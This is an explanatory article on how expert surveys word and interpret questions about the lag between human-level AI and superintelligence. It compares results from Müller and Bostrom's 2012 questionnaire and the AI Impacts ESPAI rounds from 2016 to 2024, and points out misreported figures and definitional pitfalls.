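# Asking when superintelligence will follow human-level AI: the lag question in expert surveys

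## What a lag question is and why surveys use one

Polls about when machines will match human ability go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie questioned sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. Some later polls also ask about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond human performance, in one of two ways. A calendar-date question asks what year superintelligence will first exist, or how likely it is to exist by a given year. A lag question asks how long after human-level AI superintelligence will follow, or how likely it is to exist within a given number of years after that. Respondents to a lag question are told to suppose that human-level AI will arrive, so they don't have to say when it will or believe that it ever will.

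The standard example of a lag question comes from a 2012 questionnaire, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They sent it from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to about 550 people with an interest in AI. They called human-level AI "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that could perform "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". They first asked by what year respondents would give such a machine a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. For the lag question, they asked respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to say how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, machine intelligence would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Respondents chose both percentages from a menu, and the median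 answers were 10 percent for 2 years and 75 percent for 30.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists the survey among the major ones. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley group AI Impacts has run with collaborators since 2016, includes a similar lag question.

In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence a calendar-date question about superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), he quoted Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. The possible answers were in the next 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, and never. Of the 80 people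 who replied, two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never".

Two people could both answer "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question for different reasons. One might think that human-level AI is forty years off and that superintelligence will follow a few months later. The other might think that human-level AI is five years off and that superintelligence will take another thirty. Their answers to the 2012 lag question would differ, but those answers wouldn't show whether either person expects human-level AI or superintelligence within the next decade.

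Surveys can also mix these forms. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked 21 participants to date four milestones, three for kinds of human-level performance and one for superhuman intelligence. All agreed that the superhuman milestone would come last or at the same time as others, so each person's lag could be calculated by subtraction, and for some it might be zero. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, instead fixed the lag at five years and asked which milestone, once reached, would make people expect human-level AI within that time. The replies ranged from mouse-level machine intelligence to an AI that could do AI research as well as a person, and one respondent thought the milestone had already been reached.

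### The probability terms

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true: the chance that a train arrives late may be small, while the chance that it arrives late given that it left an hour late is large. Lag questions ask for conditional probabilities. Take someone who gives HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing, and who thinks that if it does exist, superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of following within 30 years. The right answer to the lag question is 50 percent. The chance that both things happen is lower, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the definition of a conditional probability runs the same sum backwards:

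P(superintelligence within 30 years | HLMI exists) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

If this person writes 40 percent in the box, the answer contains a doubt about HLMI that the question said to set aside.

A *cumulative distribution* is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that an event has happened by then, so it never falls. Someone who says 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090 has given three points on such a curve. Müller and Bostrom's lag question asks for two points, with time measured in years since HLMI instead of calendar years.

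Surveyors can collect the points by naming probabilities and asking for years ("fixed probabilities") or by naming years and asking for probabilities ("fixed years"). In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their report on the first ESPAI, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) point out that the two formats are logically equivalent but that respondents answer them differently. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked for a year put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 40 years away, at the median, while people asked for the probability at 40 years gave 30 percent. In their 2012 questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities when they asked about the date of HLMI and fixed the years when they asked about the lag, so part of any mismatch between those two sets of answers may come from the format.

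The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. For the five answers 5, 5, 10, 15 and 60 percent, the median is 10 and the mean is 19. These are also the median and mean of the real answers for the 2-year lag in 2012. For the 30-year lag, the mean was below the median, at 62 percent against 75. Reporting means instead of medians therefore makes the same respondents look more open to superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI and less confident of it within 30. The gap can be much larger for dates, since a few people name very distant years (Müller and Bostrom offered years up to 5000). Their respondents' median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2040, and the mean was 2081.

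People most easily miss the distinction between *when* HLMI will arrive and *whether* it will. Someone can think that HLMI will come by 2060 if it comes at all, and still doubt that it will come. On a cumulative distribution, the height at which the curve levels off is the probability that HLMI ever arrives, and the speed at which the curve reaches that height reflects how soon it is expected. Sandberg and Bostrom invited people to answer "never" and reported the doubters separately. Of 35 respondents, two implied that human-level AI was impossible and three put its eventual probability between 50 and 90 percent.

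Müller and Bostrom also let respondents answer "never", but left those answers out of their average years. At the 90 percent mark, this excluded 28 people, or 16.5 percent, so the average year describes only respondents who thought the probability would get that high. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. That curve always climbs towards 100 percent, so it can't represent an answer of "never".

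A lag question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, but not that superintelligence will follow. Because the question has no "never" option, a respondent who gives a 5 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI may expect it after 50 years, or may think that machines will equal people but never greatly surpass them.

### Why ask about a lag

The clearest reason survey authors give for asking a lag question is to test a claim about speed. Grace and colleagues introduce theirs with a claim from earlier writers that once HLMI exists, AI systems will quickly become vastly better than people at everything. This is usually called an "intelligence explosion", and it would happen through a feedback loop in which machines that can do research build better machines, which do better research. The claim includes no date, so people can accept or reject it whether they expect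 HLMI next year or in two centuries. Asking for the year of superintelligence would therefore test the claim poorly, whereas asking how likely superintelligence is within two years of HLMI comes close to asking about the claim itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) keeps this purpose, presenting ESPAI's lag results for 2022 and 2023 under the question of whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

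Müller and Bostrom are less explicit about why they asked for a lag. They wanted to learn how fast experts expected these developments to come, and they took the 2-year answers to mean that experts gave a "fast takeoff" a low probability. In their method section, they explain why they coined a new term, kept the questionnaire short and stayed close to the wording of earlier polls, but not why they chose a lag over a date.

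Two further reasons are reconstructions, not reasons the surveyors gave. One is that people who disagree about when HLMI will arrive can still answer the same question about what follows it. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, the academic report on the 2009 conference survey, found strong disagreement about both the timing and the order of milestones. In the first ESPAI, the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 30 years away among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America. If both groups had to date superintelligence, their answers would mostly reflect their disagreement about HLMI rather than their views on the step after it.

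This advantage is only partial. Someone who expects HLMI in 2030 probably pictures it running on something like today's hardware and methods, while someone who expects it in 2100 pictures a world where people have had seventy more years to prepare or to run into limits. These different assumptions alone may lead them to give different answers about the lag.

The other reconstructed reason is that the lag affects how much time there would be to react. A government that waits for human-level AI before writing its rules has at most the length of the lag to write them. If the lag is two years, most of the work has to come before HLMI, whether HLMI arrives in 2035 or 2085. An arrival date alone doesn't show how much time there would be to react, but Etzioni used one to argue against worry. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took his survey results as evidence for his view.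 Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that by this logic one should ignore climate change as well.

The lag is only a rough measure of warning time. It starts when HLMI exists, but people might take a while to recognize HLMI, or impressive systems well short of it might alert them years earlier.

### Why ask for a date

The reasons for asking for a calendar date are also inferred, though fairly obvious. Such a question needs no starting milestone. One expert told Müller and Bostrom that it was unclear what a "typical human" was, and they later thought they should have said what they meant by "most" professions. A lag question has all such problems, because respondents who understand HLMI differently measure the lag from different moments. Etzioni's respondents had to understand only the definition of superintelligence,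 while the 2012 respondents had to understand two definitions.

A calendar-date question can also give the chance of superintelligence by 2060 directly. To get that figure from a lag question, an analyst has to combine the answers with a separate forecast of HLMI and make assumptions about how the two are related.

Finally, a calendar-date question does not require anyone to reason from a premise they think is false. Respondents who consider the whole idea mistaken can say "never", as a quarter of Etzioni's did. In practice the difference from a lag question is smaller, since many date questions also include a milder assumption. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume, when dating HLMI, that science would continue "without major negative disruption", and Sandberg and Bostrom ruled out a global catastrophe that halts progress. Etzioni's question had no such condition.

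Asking for a date does not guarantee a clear answer. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, remarked on how few answer options Etzioni had offered, and the longest time range covers everything from 26 years to several thousand. Dafoe and Russell noted that the headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The problem came from the answer options rather than from asking for a date. Asking experts for the probability of superintelligence by each of three years would have avoided most of it.

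### What to check in a lag result

What "within two years of HLMI" means depends on how the survey defines HLMI. Müller and Bostrom define it as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while ESPAI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two years therefore start later under ESPAI's definition, and by then much of the progress toward superintelligence may already have happened.

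Summaries of lag questions tend to leave out what respondents were told to assume. The abstract of the 2012 survey says experts expect that systems "will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years thereafter", but doesn't mention that they were told to assume HLMI would exist. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the same question as asking when respondents thought superintelligence would be developed. The figures it gives are correct, 10 percent within 2 years of HLMI and 75 percent within 30, but respondents were answering a different question, which was how soon superintelligence would follow if HLMI existed.

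The last thing to check is how a date for superintelligence was obtained. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades", but nobody in their survey gave a year for it. Adding 30 years to the median HLMI date of 2040 gives 2070. That isn't the experts' forecast, because no respondent was asked about 2070. The sum also ignores the quarter of the probability that the median respondent placed beyond 30 years, and the possibility that HLMI comes after 2040 or never.

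## How the question has been worded and what experts answered

In four surveys between 2012 and 2023, AI researchers estimated how likely superintelligence was within 2 years and within 30 years of human-level AI. The median answer for 2 years was 10 percent in every survey. For 30 years, it was 75 percent in the first survey, 50 percent in the second and 60 percent in the last two. Much of the drop after the first survey is probably due to who answered that survey. The wording also changed, and some reports on these surveys misdescribe the questions.

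### The 2012–13 questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four different groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organized in Thessaloniki. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. The AGI group had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence and its risks, and its members thought AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The EETN group belonged to the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. The TOP100 group consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

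| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group received 20 percent of the invitations but sent 42 percent of the replies, and its 30-year median was 30 percentage points above the next highest. Without that group, the 30-year median would have been between 50 and 60 percent, because the median of a pooled sample always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its groups. Müller and Bostrom counted a reply once for each group its sender belonged to, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

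Individuals disagreed even more than the groups did. The standard deviation of the 30-year answers was 35 points, compared with about 29 if they had been spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so answers must have clustered towards the two ends of the scale. The median was 75, but perhaps few respondents held a view close to it.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who found HLMI unlikely or confused would not reply. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups, urged them by personal email to respond, and got three more answers. They compared these answers with the earlier ones only on the date of HLMI, so the follow-up doesn't show how non-respondents would have answered the lag question.

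The questionnaire differs by one word from the version in the article. Respondents read about machine intelligence that greatly surpasses "the performance of any human in most professions", while the article has "every human". At a stretch, "any human" could mean that a machine only has to beat one person in each profession, but few respondents are likely to have read it that way, so the change probably didn't affect the results.

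The phrase "most professions" matters more. In their introduction, Müller and Bostrom use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", but the form did not include that definition. A machine that far outdid every lawyer, programmer and accountant but was no better than people at nursing or plumbing might meet the condition in the question without meeting the definition. The article's 75 percent chance of "superintelligence" is therefore based on answers about a weaker condition.

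The questionnaire avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" so that it would not be associated with particular groups or opinions. But the letter to the TOP100 group said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who read it could tell which debate the survey belonged to.

### The AI Impacts surveys

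AI Impacts recruits authors of recent papers at leading AI conferences, whatever their interest in human-level AI. For the 2016 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, the main meetings in machine learning, and 352 replied (21 percent). They offered a payment and left the topic out of the invitation, so that people with strong views would not be the most likely to respond. They also compared respondents with a random sample of authors who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The largest concerned experience, since respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field and non-respondents 11.1. (For this comparison they counted 406 respondents, 54 more than the number they give for the survey.)

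The 2022 round ran from June to August and drew 738 respondents from the same two conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In October 2023, AI Impacts widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, about 15 percent of the people it contacted. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool alone should not have changed the answers much.

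In all these rounds, HLMI means machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues deliberately made this test stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. In the later rounds, respondents were also told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Some respondents instead estimated when *full automation of labor* (FAOL) would arrive, meaning when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey's authors consider HLMI and FAOL nearly the same. The lag question measures time from HLMI.

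ESPAI's lag question is about machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions. The bar is higher than in Müller and Bostrom's 2012 question in that "all" replaces "most", but it may be lower in another respect. Their machine had to surpass every human, while "vastly better than humans" could mean better than the best people or better than ordinary ones. No survey has given the two wordings to random halves of a single sample, so the size and direction of the combined effect are unknown.

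AI Impacts also asks how likely it is that global technological progress will speed up dramatically after HLMI, using the same two intervals as the lag question. The table gives the medians for both questions and the number of people who answered each. Where the 2-year and 30-year parts had different numbers of answers, it gives both.

| Round | People answering on vastly better machines | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | People answering on faster technological progress | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
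|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213 and 214 | 10% | 50% | 225 | 20% | 80% |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 339 | 20% | 80% |
| 2023 | 281 and 282 | 10% | 60% | 298 and 297 | 20% | 80% |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but only about a tenth of them answered the lag question because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of topics to keep the survey short. The total sample almost quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, while the number of answers to the lag question fell by a quarter. Reporting that 2,778 researchers put the chance at 60 percent overstates the sample about tenfold.

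Answers also varied widely around the 10 percent median for 2 years. In 2016, a quarter of respondents put the chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

Grace and colleagues call the answers "remarkably stable" over the three rounds. The one change is the rise in the 30-year median from 50 to 60 percent between 2016 and 2022. A rough calculation shows how much weight it can bear. If answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard error of a median is 50 divided by the square root of the number of answers:

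- 2016: 50 / √214 ≈ 3.4 points
- 2022: 50 / √371 ≈ 2.6 points
- the difference between them: √(3.4² + 2.6²) ≈ 4.3 points

A rise of 10 points is a little over twice the last figure, so chance alone would seldom produce it. But if answers clustered at the ends of the scale, as they did in 2012, the error would be larger. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump ten points when only a few people change their minds. The rise may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

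Between 2016 and 2023, the aggregate date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, while the 2-year median stayed at 10 percent. This suggests that researchers as a group can come to expect human-level AI sooner without expecting a faster step beyond it. Each round had a new sample, so the results do not show whether individual researchers kept the same view of the lag.

In every round, respondents gave the speed-up in technology a higher probability than the arrival of vastly better machines. The two answers are compatible, because millions of cheap machines, each only slightly better than a human researcher, might make technology advance much faster before any machine is vastly better than people at every profession. The 80 percent figure therefore refers to the speed-up and is not an estimate of how likely superintelligence is, though both questions cover the same 30 years.

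Another question in this group does not involve a lag. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in under five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer in all three rounds was the middle option, 41 to 60 percent.

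The 2022 and 2023 results also help explain the higher 30-year figure of 75 percent in 2012. Müller and Bostrom's two groups of publishing AI researchers, EETN and TOP100, had 30-year medians of 55 and 50 percent, close to ESPAI's 50 and 60. This fits the view that the 75 percent came mainly from the attendees of the AGI conferences. But the two groups had only 26 and 29 people, so the match could be a coincidence, or the effects of the different wordings could have cancelled out.

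### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The group thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

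The aggregate date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042, and the date for the automation of all occupations was 2098. Neither Portfolio nor the front page of the AI Impacts website gives medians for the lag question, so anyone who needs them has to consult the paper. The latest medians in the table above date from October 2023. The front page describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

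### Mistakes in the published reports

In the journal article that reports the 2016 result, the question is about AI performing vastly better than humans "in all tasks". In the report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the phrase is "all professions". The 2016 respondents probably saw "professions" too, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those of both earlier rounds. If so, "all tasks" is a loose paraphrase in the article.

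Researchers gave ESPAI very different forecasts for tasks and occupations. In 2023 they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large. Until someone does, a writer describing the lag question should not use "tasks" and "occupations" interchangeably.

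The 2016 article also gives the 2-year median for vastly better machines but not the 30-year one. Its results table has 30-year figures only for the speed-up in technology, so the 80 percent listed there belongs to that question. The 30-year median for vastly better machines, 50 percent, is in the table that Grace and colleagues published with the 2023 results.

The January 2024 preprint on the 2023 round misstates the question about AI outperforming humans across all professions. The text gives the time points as "2 and 20 years post-HLMI", but the table gives the second as 30 years. The text also omits the word "vastly" before "outperforming". Without it the question makes little sense, because HLMI by definition already does every task better than human workers, yet the median researcher gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would meet the description two years after HLMI. The 2025 journal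 version corrects both errors.

A figure caption in the same preprint misstates the answers about the feedback argument. According to the caption, a majority since 2016 have given at least an even chance that technological progress becomes ten times faster within five years of HLMI. But the respondents judged whether an argument was broadly correct, and its conclusion was only that the feedback *could* have this effect. There was also no clear majority in 2016, when the three upper options drew 12, 17 and 21 percent of the answers, 50 percent in total, and the two lower ones drew 24 and 26 percent.

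Müller and Bostrom report the same lag figures in their article and on the survey's results page at PT-AI, but their figures for the next question, on whether the long-run impact of HLMI would be good or bad, differ between the two. The mean probabilities for the five possible outcomes add up to 100 percent in the article and 110 percent on the results page, so the article is the safer source.

### What the headlines leave out

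Every lag question in these surveys yields a 2-year and a 30-year answer, and authors have chosen different ones for their headlines. Müller and Bostrom used the 30-year answer for the "less than 30 years" in their abstract. Grace and colleagues used the 2-year answers when they summarised the 2016 result by calling explosive progress after HLMI "possible but improbable". The 2-year medians in the two surveys were identical, though comparing only the two phrases would give the impression that experts had become far more sceptical within four years. The 30-year median fell from 75 to 50 percent, but the 2016 survey had no counterpart to the AGI conference group, and even 50 percent is hard to call improbable.

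In their report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues write that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence. This is accurate only if an explosion must happen within a few years, because the median respondent thought vastly better machines were more likely than not within 30 years of HLMI.

In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom also compress the answers, writing that AI will move on from human ability to superintelligence "in 2 years (10%) to 30 years (75%)". The median respondent left a quarter of the probability for a longer wait or for never, although the range looks like a forecast with a lower and an upper limit.

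A median of 75 percent means that at least half of the respondents, when told to suppose that HLMI existed, put the chance of superintelligence within the next 30 years at 75 percent or more.

The median of 75 percent in Müller and Bostrom's survey is the middle estimate of the probability that superintelligence arrives within 30 years of HLMI, not the share of experts who expect it to. The median shows only that between 50 and 100 percent of respondents thought this more likely than not. Müller and Bostrom had each person's answer, so they could have reported the exact share.

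The median answers, 10 percent for 2 years and 75 percent for 30, also don't give a typical length for the lag. A respondent who gave both answers might think superintelligence will most likely come in the third year after HLMI, once machines have redesigned their own software, or in the twenty-ninth, after a long effort to build new hardware. Both views fit the same two answers, so the point at which this person's probability passes 50 percent could fall almost anywhere between 2 and 30 years. There may also be no such respondent, because the two medians come from separate lists of answers, and whoever is in the middle of one list may be near the end of the other.

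The phrase "experts expect" is least accurate for the respondents with the strongest publication records. Among the 29 highly cited authors in the TOP100 group, the median probability given for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 50 percent, so at least half of them gave it no better than an even chance.

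## Choosing the human-level starting point

The length of a lag depends on where the count begins. Suppose someone expects machines to reach a modest level of ability first and a more demanding level some years later. For that person,

lag from the lower milestone = lag from the higher milestone + time between the two milestones

Two surveyors who define human-level AI differently will therefore get different lags from the same respondent, even if the respondent's expectations about the future stay the same.

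Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey uses a lower starting milestone than ESPAI. Its HLMI may be useless at some professions and may cost more than the people it could replace, while ESPAI's milestone is delayed if machines fall short on even one task.

Take an invented respondent who expects the following:

- 2035: a machine does most professions as well as a typical human (the 2012 starting milestone)
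- 2043: a machine greatly surpasses every human in most professions (the 2012 end point)
- 2045: machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (ESPAI's starting milestone)
- 2055: machines are vastly better than humans at all professions (ESPAI's end point)

| Count starts at | Lag to the 2012 end point (2043) | Lag to ESPAI's end point (2055) |
|---|---|---|
| the 2012 HLMI (2035) | 8 years | 20 years |
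| ESPAI's HLMI (2045) | −2 years | 10 years |

In the right-hand column, starting from the 2012 HLMI adds the ten years between 2035 and 2045 to the lag. A negative lag, as in the left-hand column, is possible because machines may already have far surpassed every lawyer and programmer by the time they can do the last awkward task. A surveyor who combined ESPAI's starting point with the 2012 end point would be asking this respondent about something she thinks will already have happened.

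Surveyors ask for probabilities rather than lengths, but the same reasoning applies. If the lower milestone comes ten years before the higher one, then 30 years from the lower is only 20 years from the higher. There are also futures in which machines reach the lower milestone and never get to the higher one, and superintelligence in ESPAI's sense doesn't arrive in any of those. So if the end point is ESPAI's in both cases, a consistent respondent should give a probability for the lower milestone that is no higher than the one for the higher milestone:

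P(superintelligence within 30 years of the lower milestone | lower milestone exists) ≤ P(superintelligence within 30 years of the higher milestone | higher milestone exists)

### Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper

The wording of the end point matters as much. The 2023 questionnaire, published by AI Impacts, explains in a parenthesis that "vastly better than humans at all professions" means machine intelligence "that is vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Because of the "or", a large enough fall in price could meet the definition without any gain in capability.

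Suppose that on the day ESPAI's HLMI arrives, an hour of work costs $30 from a machine and $40 from a person. If the machine's price then halves every year, five years later it is 94 cents, about one-fortieth of the person's price, and the machine is no better at the job. A respondent who expects this and reads the parenthesis literally could put the chance within 30 years close to 100 percent without expecting machines to become much more capable.

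The median answer of 60 percent suggests that few people reasoned this way, or that those who did had doubts about the price. Such doubts would be reasonable, because the question covers all professions. Software may get cheaper quickly, but a machine that fits pipes or performs surgery also needs motors, materials and maintenance. Still, "more capable or cheaper" is at least as likely as "more capable" alone. If the parenthesis had any effect, it raised the answers, so the 60 percent is more likely to overstate than to understate how probable researchers think superintelligence is in the usual sense.

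Müller and Bostrom's question mentions only performance, so a cheap machine of ordinary ability would never have met it.

### Why the lower milestone got the higher probability

If the surveys differed only in their starting milestone, the 2012 respondents should have given the lower 30-year probability. But they gave 75 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent in ESPAI.

The mismatch is larger than the raw difference of 15 to 25 points. If the 2012 HLMI comes ten years before ESPAI's, then 30 years after the first is 20 years after the second. A straight line through ESPAI's later medians, 10 percent at 2 years and 60 percent at 30, gives about 42 percent at 20 years. People with the same views and the same end point in mind should then have answered about 42 percent in 2012, some 33 points below the actual answer. This is only a rough guide, because it treats two medians as if they were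 one person's beliefs.

The makeup of the sample explains a good part of it, since attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence pulled the 2012 median up. But the 30-year medians of the two groups of publishing AI researchers don't fit the inequality either. They were close to ESPAI's, and should have been lower because these researchers were also counting from the lower milestone. Their 2-year medians were lower, at 5 percent in both groups against 10 percent in every round of ESPAI. With so few replies, this could easily be chance.

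The end points may account for the rest. The difference between the two surveys' lags depends on two gaps:

ESPAI lag − 2012 lag = time between the two end points − time between the two starting milestones

For the invented respondent this is 12 − 10 = 2 years. The same professions probably cause both gaps. If nursing and plumbing are the last jobs that machines learn, they delay both ESPAI's starting milestone and its end point, because machines must also become vastly better at them. They hardly matter in the 2012 question, since a machine could pass both tests without doing manual work. The two gaps could then nearly cancel out, and the surveys would give similar lags despite their different definitions. If machines take longer to become vastly better at the hard professions than they took to match people at them, the 2012 lag would be shorter, and its higher probability would make sense.

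If respondents let doubt that HLMI will ever exist lower their answers, that would also push the answers in the observed direction. ESPAI's definition covers every task, which is a harder test than the 2012 survey's "most professions", so more people will doubt that machines can ever pass it. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 75 percent chance of following ESPAI's HLMI within 30 years, but gives that HLMI only an 80 percent chance of ever existing, might wrongly multiply the two and answer 60 percent. That would reproduce the difference between the 2012 median and the later ones, but only if the 2012 respondents had little doubt about their own HLMI or set that doubt aside, and one in six of them answered "never" when asked for the year by which it would be 90 percent likely.

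Only the sampling explanation has numbers behind it, because Müller and Bostrom published a median for each group. The end points and doubt plausibly have effects, but no one has measured either, and the two effects could be large and work in opposite directions. The absence of the expected shortfall is therefore not evidence that the starting milestone doesn't matter.

Another possibility is that many respondents don't read the definitions closely and answer a vaguer question about how soon very clever machines will follow fairly clever ones. ESPAI includes a test of how people handle definitions, and the results are strange.

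### Every task and every occupation

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 1,714 respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. Grace and colleagues point out that if occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, or nearly so. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier. In every round, respondents have put FAOL decades later than HLMI. The 2024 figures in the table come from Portfolio.

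| Round | 50% chance of ESPAI's HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022, which was AI Impacts' original figure. It moved by a year after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.)

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has nearly halved since 2022, but the ratio of the two waiting times has hardly changed. Measured from the date of each survey, FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. The gap shrank because both dates moved closer, which doesn't suggest that researchers are coming to treat the two events as one.

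The gap is also much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. The 2023 aggregate forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, only ten years apart. Researchers disagree mainly about how long the final stage might take.

When AI Impacts reports a single date for human-level AI, it generally uses the one for HLMI. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), it acknowledged that its 37-year headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers on FAOL, which it called "conceptually similar".

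Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap, including a difference in instructions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or collapses. This seems unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap, because the typical FAOL respondent would have to think a setback lasting decades quite likely.

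The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, people forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last, so they probably had a difficult job in mind. The HLMI group had no such prompt and had to think of the hardest task themselves, which they may not have done. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for every task was 24 years away, while the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because different people answered the two questions and a machine could outdo human workers at unsolved problems without solving that particular one. But they do suggest that "every task" didn't lead people to look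 for the most difficult one.

After testing the questions on people, Grace and colleagues also suggest in their preprint that respondents may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work. Uncertainty over physical work predates ESPAI. In 2012 Argyris Dentsoras, who applies AI to engineering design, wrote that he supposed HLMI should cover physical as well as mental activities, and that he had robotics in mind. But the FAOL group's own suggestions for the last automatable occupation don't fit this explanation very well. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56, and then management and the arts. If physical work had pushed FAOL into the next century, builders and electricians should have featured more.

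The other suspected misreading is that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had replaced their workers, although the instructions ruled that out. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing a report on forecasting methods can make it with the definition in front of them, so can a researcher hurrying through a survey. Full adoption could plausibly take decades longer than feasibility, so this misreading could explain a large gap even if only some respondents made it.

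ESPAI also has a third estimate, closer to the HLMI date. Researchers judged how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that progress at the same rate gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This estimate should be too early, because each researcher judged only one area, and machines won't reach human level in everything until they reach it in the slowest area.

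### What respondents picture at "that point"

In its lag question, AI Impacts first tells respondents to "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point", then asks for the chance of vastly better machines "within two years of that point" and within thirty years. Respondents have to decide for themselves what the world looks like at that point, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL shows how much their assumptions could differ.

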